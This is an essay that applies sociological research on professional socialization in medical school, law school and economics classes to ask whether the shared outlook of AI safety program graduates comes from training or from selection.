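# What research on professional socialization suggests about AI safety training programs

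## Socialization, selection and the AI safety programs

Professional socialization is the process by which trainees take on the skills, values, habits and self-image of an occupation. Sociologists began studying it in earnest around 1950, mostly in American medical schools. By 1965, Bloom's *The Sociology of Medical Education* counted at least seven large team projects on how medical students "selectively acquire the attitudes and values" of the physician's role. Other researchers asked similar questions about law schools, seminaries, religious movements and political campaigns.

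AI safety programs, a much newer kind of training, are courses and fellowships that prepare people to work on reducing harm from advanced AI, especially catastrophic harm. Their graduates often work in the same small field. If they share an outlook, it matters whether they reached it by studying the evidence or whether the field only attracted people who already held it. No published study appears to have measured professional socialization inside these programs, so anything the older research implies about them is an inference.

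### Three explanations of a shared outlook

If the graduates of a program agree with one another far more than members of the public do, they may have arrived with varied views that teachers, mentors and colleagues changed during training. Much of this can happen outside the syllabus. Vaidyanathan (2015), in *Professional Socialization in Medicine*, describes the hidden curriculum, meaning what a school teaches through its routines, rewards and examples. At orientation, for example, medical students hear that they are now physicians-in-training, and that "It's part of your identity now." Sociologists call it identity formation when trainees come to think of themselves as members of the occupation and other people begin to treat them as members.

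The graduates may instead have made only a situational adjustment, behaving and talking as their surroundings demanded without any lasting change of values. Vaidyanathan quotes a medical student who does things they think are wrong, explains that "I've got to play the game", and hopes to practice differently after graduation. Schools with more power over their students probably produce more of this adjustment. Becker, in *Making the Grade Revisited*, argues that college students build a defensive culture against grading they regard as arbitrary, and that such a culture need not arise among music pupils who help to set their own goals, or at a language school that gives no tests. Participants have little to defend themselves against in a free, ungraded course, but rather more in a fellowship whose mentors can help them get a job.

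The remaining explanation is selection. The members of a group may agree because of who applied, who got in and who stayed, rather than because of training. Selection can also continue after admission. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026), in *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?*, found that American students become more liberal during college whatever their major, and that they drift toward instructors who share their politics. At one large public university, the researchers used accidents of scheduling that changed who taught a course when a student took it. They found no effect of instructors' partisanship on students', which suggests that a correlation between the two could be mistaken for influence when it comes from sorting.

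In anticipatory socialization, people adopt a group's outlook before they join because they expect to belong to it. A survey on their first day can't distinguish them from people who had always agreed with the group. The discussion below therefore groups anticipatory socialization with selection, although it is strictly a kind of influence.

### A worked example: economics students and small donations

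Many studies have found that economics students are less generous than other students. In *Selection or indoctrination*, Bauman and Rose (2011) used administrative records from the University of Washington to study whether economics classes cause the difference or whether less generous people choose economics. Between 1999 and 2002, students who registered online for the next quarter could give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to Affordable Tuition Now (ATN), which lobbied for "sensible tuition rates" and financial aid. Each group received money from about 10 percent of students in a given quarter. The records covered 8,743 students and contained each student's major, any quarters in which they took economics, and every decision to give or not.

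In *The Dismal Education*, a *New York Times* article, Bauman (2011) reports the raw percentages of students who donated in a given quarter. About 5 percent of economics majors gave to WashPIRG, compared with 8 percent of other arts and sciences majors. For ATN, the figures were 10 percent and almost 15 percent.

Taken alone, those gaps fit either explanation. A little algebra shows what more one needs. Let T₀ and T₁ be the share of givers among students who take economics, before and after their classes, and let C₀ and C₁ be the share among comparable students who take none, over the same period. Then

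T₁ − C₁ = (T₀ − C₀) + [(T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)].

The left side is the gap observed at the end. On the right, T₀ − C₀ is the gap that existed before the classes began, which is selection. The term in square brackets is how much more the economics students changed than the others, which may be an effect of training. The equation is true by arithmetic, but interpreting the bracketed term as the effect of training assumes that without the classes the economics students would have changed as much as the others did.

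Bauman and Rose could follow the same students' giving at one university before and after an economics class, so they could test for both selection and socialization. They found selection among economics majors, who gave less than other students but whose later giving showed no significant negative effect from taking economics classes. Among students who took some economics but majored in something else, the classes did reduce later giving. On this measure, then, economics teaching had the least effect on the students who went on to join the field.

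The lack of a statistically significant effect on the majors does not establish that the effect is zero, and with only 5 percent of them giving to WashPIRG, the rate could not fall much further. "Selection" here also means only that the difference existed when the university's records began. Bauman mentions other research in which exposure to economics before university reduced giving. The same may have happened to these majors in high school, or they may have been "born guilty", and university records cannot distinguish between the two.

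Readers of the newspaper article raised a different objection on Bauman's website, Stand-Up Economist. Economics majors may lean toward free markets and think the two groups useless or harmful, and students in general may grow more skeptical of such causes with age. Bauman replied that comparing students with their own earlier selves removes fixed differences such as gender or prior politics, and that the analysis took age into account. This deals fairly well with differences in who the students were, but it does not settle what the classes changed in them. Bauman and Rose concede this in the last paragraph of the journal article, where they write that economics training might reduce gifts to a group like WashPIRG because students "become more educated" rather than more selfish. They thought this harder to argue for ATN, which aimed to bring outside money to the students themselves.

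### Facts, values and identity

A student who stops giving may care less about other people, which is a change of values, or may now believe that the money does no good, which is a change of factual belief. The donation records look the same in both cases.

AI safety raises at least three questions that should be kept apart. How likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and how soon, is a question of fact, however uncertain the answer. How much such a catastrophe would matter compared with other problems is a question of value. Whether preventing it is my work is a question of identity. People can change their answer to one of these without changing their answers to the others. If someone measures a problem's importance by multiplying its probability by the harm it would do, and raises the probability from 1 percent to 10 percent, the problem becomes ten times as important to them without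 any change in their values. Many people might accept the higher figure and still never think of the problem as their job.

The older studies mostly measured values and identity. Bloom describes separate investigations of medical students' self-image as physicians and of their attitudes toward the doctor-patient relationship. One researcher asked students whether they had thought of themselves as doctors or as students when they last dealt with a patient, and found that the share answering "doctor" rose with each year of school. Other researchers asked whether idealistic students became cynical. Forecasts of catastrophe differ from values and identity because evidence bears on them directly. If participants' estimates of risk rise during a course, the cause may be pressure from a like-minded group or good teaching, and researchers would have to ask participants for their reasons as well as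 their numbers to find out which. Anyone's estimates might also shift over a few months of AI progress, even without a course. So evidence that a medical school changed its students' self-image is only weak grounds for expecting an AI safety course to change forecasts.

### Four ways of studying training

In field observation, researchers spend months among trainees, watching and interviewing them. Sociologists from the University of Chicago studied the University of Kansas medical school this way. The method is good at showing how a school influences its students, and it is probably the best way to detect situational adjustment, because observers hear what students say when faculty are absent. But it can't show how the same students would have developed elsewhere, and it tends to cover a single school. The Chicago group held that Kansas was typical, but Bloom cites evidence from other researchers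 that medical schools differed considerably in their values.

A before-and-after survey asks trainees the same questions at the start and end of a program, ideally with a comparison group. Researchers at Cornell began with this design for a six-month program in comprehensive patient care, but added observation and interviews after deciding that they could not understand the program apart from the four years of medical school around it. Surveys measure the size of a change and show how much trainees agreed when they arrived. Without a comparison group, they cannot separate the effects of training from those of other events during the same period. Respondents may also give the answers expected in their setting, and Vaidyanathan notes that the same student may understand the same question differently a few years later.

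In a no-show comparison, researchers compare participants with accepted applicants who did not take part. Everyone in both groups wanted to join and passed the same admissions process, which removes much of the selection bias. But the no-shows may have had more doubts from the beginning, and researchers could mistake that difference for an effect of the program. To check for this, they need records from before anyone dropped out, such as application forms. A lottery among applicants of similar quality would be better, and a program that turns most of them away could in principle run one.

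At Western Reserve, a medical school in Ohio, researchers followed 20 students through their four years and returned to them five years after graduation. Long follow-up like this is the natural test of situational adjustment, which ought to fade once the setting changes. But by then former trainees have had jobs, colleagues and families, any of which may have sustained or weakened the outlook they had in training. Even in medicine, researchers disagree about whether such changes last. According to Vaidyanathan, some think that students' loss of idealism recedes toward graduation, and others think that it persists.

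The economics study resembles the before-and-after surveys, but it tracked behavior instead of answers. This was an advantage because a student registering for classes online had little reason to try to impress an economics teacher. The study had no long follow-up, so it is unknown how long the lower giving lasted.

### AI safety programs at the end of 2026

People usually enter the field through an introductory course, a part-time program of readings and small-group discussion. BlueDot Impact, a large provider that grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge, runs courses of 25 to 40 hours, taken in one intensive week or over several weeks. Research fellowships require much more commitment. They are funded, usually full-time placements that last a few months under a named mentor. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory from November, lists many of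 them. LASR Labs in London puts small teams on a project for 13 weeks with a stipend of £15,000. The Astra Fellowship in Berkeley lasts five months, pays $8,400 a month and requires no earlier experience of AI safety. MATS, the best-known, ran for ten weeks in autumn 2026. Policy fellowships prepare people for work on the governance of AI. GovAI, a research organization, took applications in November for summer fellowships in London and Washington, including a London track for people in communications, policy, operations and program management.

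People move between these programs in a rough order, though it isn't required. Most BlueDot Impact participants begin with a general course on AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) and then specialize; BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* page strongly recommends taking the general course first. Engineers may then attend ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp that Larkin calls a skills on-ramp to the research programs. MATS fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding. Admission becomes more selective along the way. Larkin cites estimates from a roadmap posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum: the selective full-time programs accept around 3 to 10 percent of applicants, part-time remote ones closer to 20 percent, and the AI company Anthropic's fellowship about 1.6 percent of more than 2,000.

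Each stage therefore both trains people and filters them, which makes it hard to say what produced any agreement among those who finish. Competition also gives applicants a reason to prepare. MATS encourages them to read about each research track and its mentors before they apply, and Larkin points them to one mentor's written guidance on how to approach an application. This advice is sensible, but following it is also a plausible route for anticipatory socialization, which would take place before any program could hand out a first questionnaire.

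The organizers openly aim to change participants' careers. MATS describes reducing the risks of powerful AI as one of the world's most urgent challenges and says that it is training the next generation of researchers and founders. When BlueDot Impact launched in 2022, its founders reasoned that people would be more likely to switch into the field if they met to study it over a sustained period and explored its jobs together. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* now tells applicants that they will leave "with a view on which problems matter most" and on which path suits them, so they are expected to form a value judgment and the beginnings of an identity. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* puts selection before training: "We find people who could help, and we support them".

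## Medical school: absorbing a profession's values or adapting to school

In the 1950s, two groups of American sociologists studied medical students and disagreed about what medical school did to them. Robert Merton and colleagues at Columbia University worked mainly at Cornell's medical school. *The Student-Physician* (1957), which Merton edited with George Reader and Patricia Kendall, describes students gradually acquiring the values and self-image of a doctor. The Chicago group, Howard Becker, Blanche Geer, Everett Hughes and Anselm Strauss, studied medical students at the University of Kansas. Their book, *Boys in White* (1961), describes students who continued to think and act as students until they graduated, and who worked out together how to get through school.

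Both groups studied students who had come to think alike. If the Columbia group was right, doctors should keep the outlook they acquired at school when they enter practice, whereas the Chicago group's account implies that much of it should fade once they no longer have teachers to satisfy.

### The student as a junior doctor

Merton's definition of socialization, which Bloom quotes, covers groups that people hope to join as well as those they belong to, so it includes anticipatory socialization. The Columbia researchers saw medical school as part of the medical profession. In their account, faculty treat students as junior colleagues and guide them as quickly as possible toward full partnership.

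Mary Jean Huntington asked medical students whether they had felt like doctors when they last dealt with a patient. The share who answered "doctor" rose over the course of training, which she took to mean that a professional self-image develops gradually. But the students' encounters with patients probably changed too. Students spent their first two years mostly in classes and the last two on hospital wards, so a fourth-year student was more likely to have just examined someone who expected to see a doctor. The answers might therefore reflect how other people had recently treated the students rather than a lasting self-image. Asking the same students how they thought of themselves at home would help separate the two.

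The results were less clear-cut in a questionnaire study on a related subject, *Development and psychometric evaluation of an instrument for medical students’ self-assessment of professionalism* (2026). Students rated their own professionalism highly, but the ratings did not generally rise with year of study. On professionalism toward society, students in their final, practical year rated themselves lower than first-year students did. The researchers suggest that experience had made them more aware of how complex a doctor's responsibilities are. If so, people can rate themselves lower even as their judgment improves.

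Renée Fox's chapter in *The Student-Physician*, "Training for Uncertainty", says more about how a school might produce a professional outlook. According to the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, Fox observed Cornell students across the four years and drew on student diaries. Early on, students discover that there is far more medical knowledge than they can master. They then find that medicine itself has not settled some questions. This leaves them with the harder problem of telling their own ignorance from the limits of the field. A student who can't hear a heart murmur, for example, may not know whether it is too faint for anyone to hear or whether a better student would have heard it. Students' confidence grows as they gain skill and move to the wards, but doubt tends to return as they take on new kinds of work.

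Fox argued that schools teach students to cope with this, whether or not anyone planned it. She argued that they also teach detached concern, which means caring about patients while keeping enough distance to treat them well. Outsiders could easily mistake this for coldness. Her argument makes it plausible that doctors need these attitudes, but it doesn't show that medical school produces them. Students might learn them equally well in their first year of practice.

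Some of the Columbia group's own work also casts doubt on how much medical schools teach values. In his 1961 doctoral dissertation, David Caplovitz studied the teachers whom students named as outstanding and the students whom teachers thought most promising. Students and teachers judged each other by skill and knowledge, and Caplovitz concluded that the school put much less emphasis on acquiring medical values. Students might have learned those values later, as interns, or they might have arrived with them, in which case nobody would single out a student for values the whole class shared.

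### Getting through school at Kansas

In *How I Learned What a Crock Was*, Becker (1993) recalls arriving at Kansas in the fall of 1955 with little idea of what to study. He joined six third-year students in internal medicine for six weeks, attending their classes and following them as they examined patients. Each morning they went from bed to bed with a senior physician, who questioned the students about the patients.

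A student remarked that one very talkative patient with many complaints was "really a crock." Becker asked what this meant, and the student said it referred to psychosomatic illness. The next patient had a stomach ulcer, which the physician used as an example of psychosomatic illness, so Becker suggested that this man must be a crock too. Another student explained that he was not, because he really had an ulcer. After more cases and many more questions, Becker and the students agreed to define a crock as a patient who has multiple complaints but no physical disease that anyone can find.

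Becker then asked why students minded crocks. They said they could learn nothing from them, which was odd because physicians liked to point out that most patients in an ordinary practice would be like that. But the only advice teachers gave about crocks was to talk to them, and students felt they had learned this from the first one. They wanted to hear heart murmurs and see diabetics, which they could not do from books. Crocks also took a long time to examine, and students were always short of time. Finally, crocks had no disease that a student could hope to cure.

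The Chicago group used "perspective" to mean a shared way of thinking and acting that people develop to deal with a common problem. The students all had far more to learn than they had time for. They dealt with this partly by valuing what the researchers called clinical experience (first-hand contact with disease) and medical responsibility (work in which a doctor's mistake could do serious harm). Students also acted on these perspectives. A student who had seen three heart attacks would trade patients with one who had seen three cases of diabetes, so that neither wasted time on a familiar disease.

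Freidson points out in *Medical Personnel* that the Kansas students absorbed both values from the faculty. Lecturers often described how mistakes endanger patients, and in an argument about treatment, only someone with more clinical experience could answer a claim based on it. But students used these values in ways the faculty had not anticipated or approved, such as paying less attention to basic science. The values also seemed to affect their choice of career. Internal medicine, general surgery and pediatrics were popular, while dermatology and allergy were not, because students thought these two fields involved little danger or little variety.

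The Chicago group denied that students took on the role of a doctor. The hospital kept serious responsibility from them, which constantly reminded them that they were not doctors. Students also acted cooperatively with the faculty while being more independent and critical among themselves. The Columbia group also saw a close-knit student society, at Cornell, but thought it upheld standards that students and faculty shared. According to Bloom, the two groups agreed that these societies began when students joined forces to cope with the academic demands of the first year, and that this cooperation then spread to much of the rest of their lives.

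### The fate of idealism

Many medical educators in the 1950s feared that too much concern with science was dehumanizing future doctors. The psychologist Leonard Eron measured the cynicism of medical, law and nursing students, then measured the same students again later in their training. The medical students had become more cynical and the law and nursing students less so, which seemed to confirm the educators' fear. However, the law students had started out quite cynical and the medical students humanitarian, and these two groups finished at about the same level.

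This convergence makes it harder to blame medicine in particular. Perhaps both groups became more like other educated adults their age. The medical students may also have first scored as unusually humanitarian because they had recently been trying to persuade admissions committees that they wanted to help people.

Other researchers reported similar declines using different measures. Gordon and Mensh compared first-year students with seniors at a large western school and concluded that students came to value benevolence less and less. But their forced-choice test measured the importance of each value only relative to the others. A student's score for benevolence could fall because another value had come to matter more, even if the student cared about patients as much as before.

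Becker and Geer challenged the usual interpretation in a 1958 article, "The Fate of Idealism in Medical School". On their account, students arrive with a sincere but vague wish to help people. Faced with a mass of facts and a series of examinations, they then concentrate on passing. Much of what they say during this period sounds cynical, but it is mainly about school. Calling a patient a "crock", for example, sounds like contempt for a suffering person, but much of the complaint was that the patient took up time and taught the student nothing. As graduation approaches, students begin to think about their future practice, and their idealism returns in a more specific form. Someone who once wanted to "help people" might now want a practice with enough time to examine each patient properly.

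If this is right, a general scale of benevolence could miss the recovery, because it measures the vague ideal that the student has outgrown. That is a reasonable point, but it makes the theory hard to test, because supporters could attribute any fall in idealism to the pressures of school and any failure to recover to the wrong questionnaire. The best evidence against the theory would probably come from doctors who remained cynical in jobs without those pressures. The idealism of graduating students may itself be a situational adjustment, because they expect others to start treating them as doctors.

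### What should last after graduation

Both accounts predict that new doctors will soon feel like doctors, because everybody will treat them as doctors. The predictions differ for later in their careers. If school gives people lasting values, doctors from schools with different values should keep practicing differently even when they work side by side. If people mostly adapt to their surroundings, doctors from the same school should begin to practice differently as they take jobs in different settings, and each should come to resemble their new colleagues.

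The closest thing to a test in Bloom's review is a study of general practitioners in North Carolina, published in 1956. Osler Peterson and colleagues watched doctors work in their offices, patients' homes and hospitals, and compared the quality of their work with their medical school records. Among doctors aged 28 to 35, those with better records tended to practice better medicine. After 35 the relationship essentially disappeared. On average, more years in practice went with better performance among doctors who had done badly in school, and with worse performance among those who had done well.

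Bloom thought the practicing doctor's situation seemed to have taken over as the main influence. This is some evidence for the Chicago view, but I would not put much weight on it here. Peterson compared doctors of different ages at one time, so the older ones had trained in an earlier period, when a good record may have meant something else. The study was also mainly about competence, which could fade for different reasons than values do. Freidson reviewed the few systematic studies of medical practice and found at best a very weak link between education and later performance. Doctors' work setting seemed to matter more, although he called the evidence "scanty and poor".

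Observation at Kansas or Cornell could not settle the question, partly because neither group of researchers had yet seen what became of its students. The schools also differed greatly, since Kansas was a state-supported Midwestern school with a traditional curriculum, while Cornell was private and experimenting with new ways of teaching. Perhaps Cornell treated its students as colleagues and Kansas did not, in which case both groups could have been right about the school they studied. The researchers also started from different theories. Those from Columbia were looking for links between school and profession, while those from Chicago said openly that they were looking for gaps between aspirations and reality. With only two schools, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement came from the schools and how much from the sociologists.

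Reports from elsewhere were mixed. At Buffalo, George Miller found suspicion and distrust between students and faculty, much as Becker had at Kansas. At Western Reserve, which had rebuilt its curriculum to make students partners in learning, many still feared they would not graduate, but only a minority seem to have become defensive. Studying more schools would help, but selection would again be a problem, because Miller also showed that three medical schools of similar size and funding admitted different types of students. Differences between their graduates might therefore have existed before medical school. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow students at several schools from before admission until well into their careers.

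### How the hidden curriculum works

The disagreement was about whether students absorbed the profession's outlook at all. Later researchers were more interested in how they absorbed it. In 1998 the sociologist Frederic Hafferty published an influential account of medicine's hidden curriculum. Morley, Roseamelia and colleagues (2013) note in *Decline of medical student idealism in the first and second year of medical school* that faculty often don't openly acknowledge this curriculum's influence.

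Students can absorb a profession's values from role models. Medical students watch senior doctors for years and can learn from a passing remark what those doctors respect. Research fellows in AI safety similarly work with a mentor for months. In a 2008 study that Morley and colleagues cite, students reported hearing derogatory comments about family medicine from teachers, in lectures and conversation, and from residents (doctors in specialist training) and other students. A student could easily conclude from such comments that family medicine is for weaker doctors, though no syllabus teaches this.

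Jokes can also convey a profession's values. Becker several times heard people at Kansas dismiss dermatology with the line "You can't kill anybody and you can't cure anybody." To find this funny, one has to accept that a real doctor's work is dangerous, which again reflects the value of medical responsibility. A student can also repeat a joke without having to defend the opinion behind it.

Rewards may matter more than either. Caplovitz found that lecturers picked out promising students by their knowledge. When lecturers do this, students will see that they need to work on their knowledge, even if the lecturers also praise compassion. In *Exploring the Hidden Curriculum’s Impact on Medical Students* (2020), one student observed that some people who wanted to join the surgical society adopted "a certain persona" and were more accepted for it, which sounds like situational adjustment. Another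 student spoke of "setting aside your own values and ideas" and taking up the profession's, which suggests a deeper change.

The researchers noticed conflict between personal and professional identity among students but not among their tutors, and suggested that time and seniority might resolve it. Selection could produce the same pattern, since people who never resolved the conflict may have been less likely to stay and become tutors. Similarly, some students may have looked down on family medicine before they heard a teacher do so, and the only way to find out is to ask them when they arrive.

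### A survey of the first two years

Morley and colleagues did question students in their first month. They surveyed students at a medical school in the northeastern United States that admits about 160 students a year and gives them almost no contact with patients in the first two years. First-year and second-year students filled in a paper questionnaire during a compulsory class in August 2010 and again in May 2011. Response rates ranged from 87.5 to 99.4 percent, giving 596 responses in all.

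Students rated how important different considerations were in their choice of medicine and of a specialty, and how strongly they agreed with statements about primary care. The researchers combined related answers into scores with an overall average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The idealism score, for example, drew mainly on students' desire to serve their community, help disadvantaged patients, work in primary care and make a difference in people's lives. The table shows averages for three of these scores and for two of the original ratings, which run from 1 to 5.

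| Measure | First-years, August | First-years, May | Second-years, August | Second-years, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idealism in choosing medicine (score) | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Status and income (score) | −0.15 | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Antagonistic view of primary care (score) | −0.24 | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Importance of high income (rating) | 2.80 | 3.09 | 3.33 | 3.30 |
| Importance of serving my community (rating) | 4.42 | 4.24 | 4.35 | 4.36 |

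After adjusting for background characteristics such as race, gender and marital status, Morley and colleagues found that concern with status and income rose across the four groups (p < 0.001). The decline in idealism narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). They concluded that idealism probably begins to decline earlier than some previous studies suggested.

The main weakness, as the researchers say themselves, is that the first-years and second-years were different people. The ethics board did not allow the researchers to identify respondents, so they could not even match a student's answers in August with the same student's answers in May. But the design does allow a rough check of whether the two classes were alike. Only a summer separates the end of the first year from the start of the second, so if the classes were alike, first-years in May should have given much the same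 answers as second-years in August.

They did for idealism, with averages of −0.06 and −0.07. Nearly all of the decline took place within one class during its first year, as one would expect if the early academic grind were responsible. The check fails for primary care, because neither class became much more antagonistic toward it during the year and most of the difference lies between the two classes. The second-years may have been more hostile to it from the beginning, so this result is weak evidence that the school taught them to be. Concern with status and income falls in between, since it rose during the first year but differed more between the classes.

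The changes were also modest. Second-years in May still rated serving their community far above a high income. Across all four surveys, white students scored about 0.59 lower on idealism than other students, a larger difference than the fall of 0.24 during the first year. Morley and colleagues did not investigate why idealism fell, but they mention growing awareness of debt and the hidden curriculum as possible causes. Because the surveys stopped before the clinical years, they could not show whether idealism returned before graduation.

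### Students negotiate, and they arrive different

Recent sociologists have mostly moved away from the idea that a school simply imposes its values on students. Jenkins, Underman and colleagues (2021), in *The Resurgence of Medical Education in Sociology*, reviewed more than 200 articles and books published since 2000. They describe trainees as actively negotiating their identities, using opportunities the school provides and influenced by their peers. They trace this view to *Boys in White*, but they also keep part of the Columbia account, since trainees still learn their roles from senior physicians, who pass on the profession's culture.

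Negotiation includes resistance, as when limits on working hours threatened the professional identity that surgical residents had acquired in training. Jenkins and colleagues also cite research suggesting that students may shed empathy to protect themselves from stress. If so, the loss of empathy is partly a way of coping, and a questionnaire could not distinguish it from a change in what students value.

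An earlier study, Broadhead's *Professional identity and private life* (1978), examined how medical students combined their new identity with others they already had, such as spouse or parent. He argued that students adapt to their situation at school but also partly reshape it with perspectives from outside. For some, mostly men with families, becoming a doctor seemed to fulfill their other identities too. Women, and students who thought of themselves as adults, had more trouble, and some felt that the school treated them like children.

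Some of these differences predate medical school. Jenkins and colleagues report a 2020 study by Olsen and Gebremariam, who found that students with degrees in the humanities or interpretive social sciences entered medical school with more empathy than those from science and engineering, and also left with more. Even if selection explains this gap, the school may still have changed both groups. If every student lost the same amount of empathy during training, the gap would be the same at graduation as at entry.

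## Law school: learning a professional language

Calling a patient a "crock" made sense only to people who shared the Kansas students' view of what they needed from patients. Law students have much more new language to learn, because lawyers do most of their work in words. That makes law school a good place to study whether people pick up an outlook when they learn a vocabulary and a way of arguing.

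Elizabeth Mertz, a law professor who also trained as an anthropologist, studied the professional language of law school through recordings of classes. *The Language of Law School* (2007), an American Bar Foundation newsletter article about her research, shares its title with her book from the same year. Mertz chose eight American law schools, three elite, two regional and three local, and her team recorded a first-semester contract law course at each. Observers in the classroom coded every speaking turn, noting its length, the speaker's gender and race, and whether the student had volunteered or been called on. The team also interviewed professors and small groups of students who were willing. Because every course covered contract law, differences between the classes were less likely to come from the material.

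### From a story to an appeal

One class discussed *Sullivan v. O'Connor*, in which an entertainer sued a plastic surgeon who she said had disfigured her, and the surgeon appealed. The professor asked a student what errors the appeal alleged. She answered that, according to the defense, the judge should have let the jury consider only out-of-pocket expenses. The professor called this rather general and asked how the case got to the appellate court. The student started again with the patient, a woman who wanted something, but the professor interrupted and repeated the question. The student then said that the defendant disagreed with how the trial court awarded damages.

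The professor asks again, and tells a joke about an inexperienced Southern lawyer who, when the Supreme Court asked how he had got there, replied that he had come by river. Finally the student says, "It was appealed." The professor repeats "appealed" and bases the next question on it.

Mertz calls this uptake, when a teacher works part of a student's answer into the next question. Professors do little of it in the Socratic method, in which they teach by questioning students about a case. This student had already talked sensibly about money, a person and a disagreement, but she got uptake only when she named a step in legal procedure. The correction had some substance, because a defendant can disagree with a judgment and do nothing about it, whereas an appeal asks a higher court to review it. Students can learn the same lesson from the joke, because they are laughing at a lawyer who took the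 question in its everyday sense.

In another class, a student began by describing the plaintiff as a youthful man. The professor interrupted with a joke about his looks, then said he wanted only the argument for each side's way of measuring damages. One side wanted the cost of completing the work and the other the loss in value. Even professors who mostly lectured asked and answered questions of this kind themselves. At all eight schools, students learned to ask which court had decided a case, at what stage, and under which doctrine or statute. They also learned to separate the holding, the authoritative part of a decision, from anything else the judge wrote.

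### What the language leaves out

Mertz argues that this way of talking filters out the moral and social side of a conflict. Professors sometimes allowed quite broad discussion of that side, but they accepted loose speculation about people's circumstances while demanding more and more precision about legal texts. A student could reasonably infer that lawyers can have opinions about social context but can't be right or wrong about it.

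Professors also invent dialogue for the people in a case. In a dispute between a roofing company and a household called the Greens, one professor made up lines for the company to fit its legal position, saying in effect that there might or might not be a deal. According to Mertz, such speeches make people sound as though they had been thinking about legal strategy all along, and they leave out whatever else mattered to the Greens.

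Mertz concludes that legal reasoning forms "a closed linguistic system" that can absorb any social detail without changing its core assumptions. She contrasts lawyers, who must contest any data that would hurt their client, with social scientists, who must eventually revise theories that conflict with the data. This comparison seems a little unfair to lawyers, since the other side in court has a strong incentive to present the unwelcome data. Mertz grants that hearing both sides is a strength of the system, and that the filter can protect people from prejudice. For example, a judge who has to decide whether two people made a valid contract has less room to ask which of them is more respectable.

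Who gets to speak the language may also matter more than the language itself. In six of the eight classes, men spoke more often than women and for disproportionately longer. The other two classes were both taught by women at local schools. Mertz points out that when women and students of color stay silent, the class never hears about experiences that only they could have shared.

The recordings are good evidence of what professors reward, because the same pattern appeared at schools of different rank and under teachers with different philosophies. They are much weaker evidence of what students believed. The student who said "It was appealed" may have still thought that the surgeon's treatment of his patient was what mattered. That would be situational adjustment, but in class it would sound the same as a change of outlook. *From Idealists to Hired Guns* (Bliss, 2018) cites research by Debra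 Schleef, who found that most law students had little trouble keeping their true beliefs separate from what they did as lawyers. A before-and-after survey is a better test of whether beliefs change than recordings are.

### Small changes in attitude at Wisconsin

Erlanger and Klegon (1978), in *Socialization Effects of Professional School*, surveyed law students at the University of Wisconsin twice. They mailed a questionnaire to the incoming class in the summer of 1973, before classes began, and another in March 1975, late in the students' second year. Of the roughly 290 students who had enrolled, the analysis covers 136 who answered both times, all of them white because few nonwhite students responded.

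| Measure | Summer 1973 | March 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers should lead in working toward social change (agreement, 1–5) | 4.22 | 4.11 |
| Free or cheap work for the poor is part of a lawyer's obligation (agreement, 1–5) | 4.18 | 3.95 |
| Estate planning for the very rich uses a lawyer's special skills (rating, 1–9) | 6.38 | 7.15 |
| Investigating government agencies as Ralph Nader did uses those skills (rating, 1–9) | 6.87 | 6.20 |
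| Would like a job with some social reform content | 49% | 36% |
| Chance to do free work for the poor definitely not important in choosing a job | 28% | 56% |

Students' opinions about what lawyers owe society hardly changed. About three-quarters of the students called themselves liberals or radicals at the start, and nearly two-thirds still did in 1975. Their views also didn't converge, though one would expect them to if the school were teaching a single outlook. Students rated 24 legal jobs on how much each used a lawyer's special skills, and the average standard deviation of the ratings was 1.46 before law school and 1.45 afterwards.

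Some individual ratings did change. Tax work and estate planning rose, while the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's investigations and the radical lawyer William Kunstler's political trials fell. In interviews, students explained that Nader had no client and did not need a law degree for his work. Major civil liberties and desegregation suits stayed near the top of the list, so students had not turned against reform in general. They seem to have learned a narrower idea of what counts as legal work. Of the survey's findings, this is the closest to Mertz's filter, since someone could sympathize with all of Nader's goals and still come to think that pursuing them was not a lawyer's work.

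All 15 students the researchers interviewed in 1976 felt that their biggest change had been learning to "think like a lawyer". By this they meant things like telling legal issues from nonlegal ones, seeing several sides of a problem and expressing themselves unemotionally. The students noticed a large change in how they reasoned, but the questionnaires showed only small changes in their values.

The study had no control group, and Erlanger and Klegon thought it more likely to exaggerate the school's influence than to understate it, because the political climate was changing and people may become less radical anyway as they take on responsibilities. But Erlanger and Klegon also acknowledged that their questions might have missed some deeper change. Two studies done at about the same time at quite different law schools had very similar results.

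### Larger changes in motivation and wellbeing

Sheldon and Krieger (2004), in *Does Legal Education Have Undermining Effects on Law Students?*, found more change. They followed students through law school at one institution, then studied the first year at another. At the first school, new students reported higher wellbeing than a comparison group of undergraduates, but their wellbeing had fallen sharply by the end of the first year. Their intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, also fell. The loss of wellbeing was associated with valuing community service less and appearance more. These declines persisted through the second and third years, whereas Becker and Geer thought medical students regained their idealism toward graduation. The basic results also held for first-year students at the second school.

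The comparison with undergraduates makes it unlikely that law simply attracts unhappy people. The fall in service values is harder to interpret. Exhausted and anxious students might give lower ratings to anything that would take more effort, and correlations can't show whether losing an ideal made students unhappy or unhappiness made them lose it.

Sheldon and Krieger also found that students with the most intrinsic motivation got the highest grades, but that high grades then predicted a shift toward lucrative careers and away from service. Similarly, at Wisconsin, interest in working for a large firm rose among students who made the Dean's List three or four times in their first two years and fell among those who never made it, although both groups had heard the same kind of classroom talk. The simplest explanation is that large firms recruit students with good grades, so working for one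 becomes more realistic as grades improve. But professors also give good grades for using legal language well, so the best students may be those it has influenced most.

### How Harvard students explained corporate jobs

In *Making Elite Lawyers*, Granfield (1992) used questionnaires, classroom observation and in-depth interviews to study why most Harvard law students chose corporate practice, whatever their politics. As many as 70 percent of first-year students in 1986 said they wanted to practice public interest law, which broadly means representing people and groups the legal system has neglected. Few third-year students expected to start anywhere but a large private firm.

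Later accounts of the survey differ on what its 2 percent figure measures. *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice* (Erlanger, Cahill and colleagues, 1996) reports that 2 percent of the students with such an interest preferred a job in legal aid, whereas Bliss says 2 percent of third-years planned to take any public interest job. The first figure would not count students who preferred other kinds of public interest work. The first-years and third-years were different people, as in the medical school survey of idealism.

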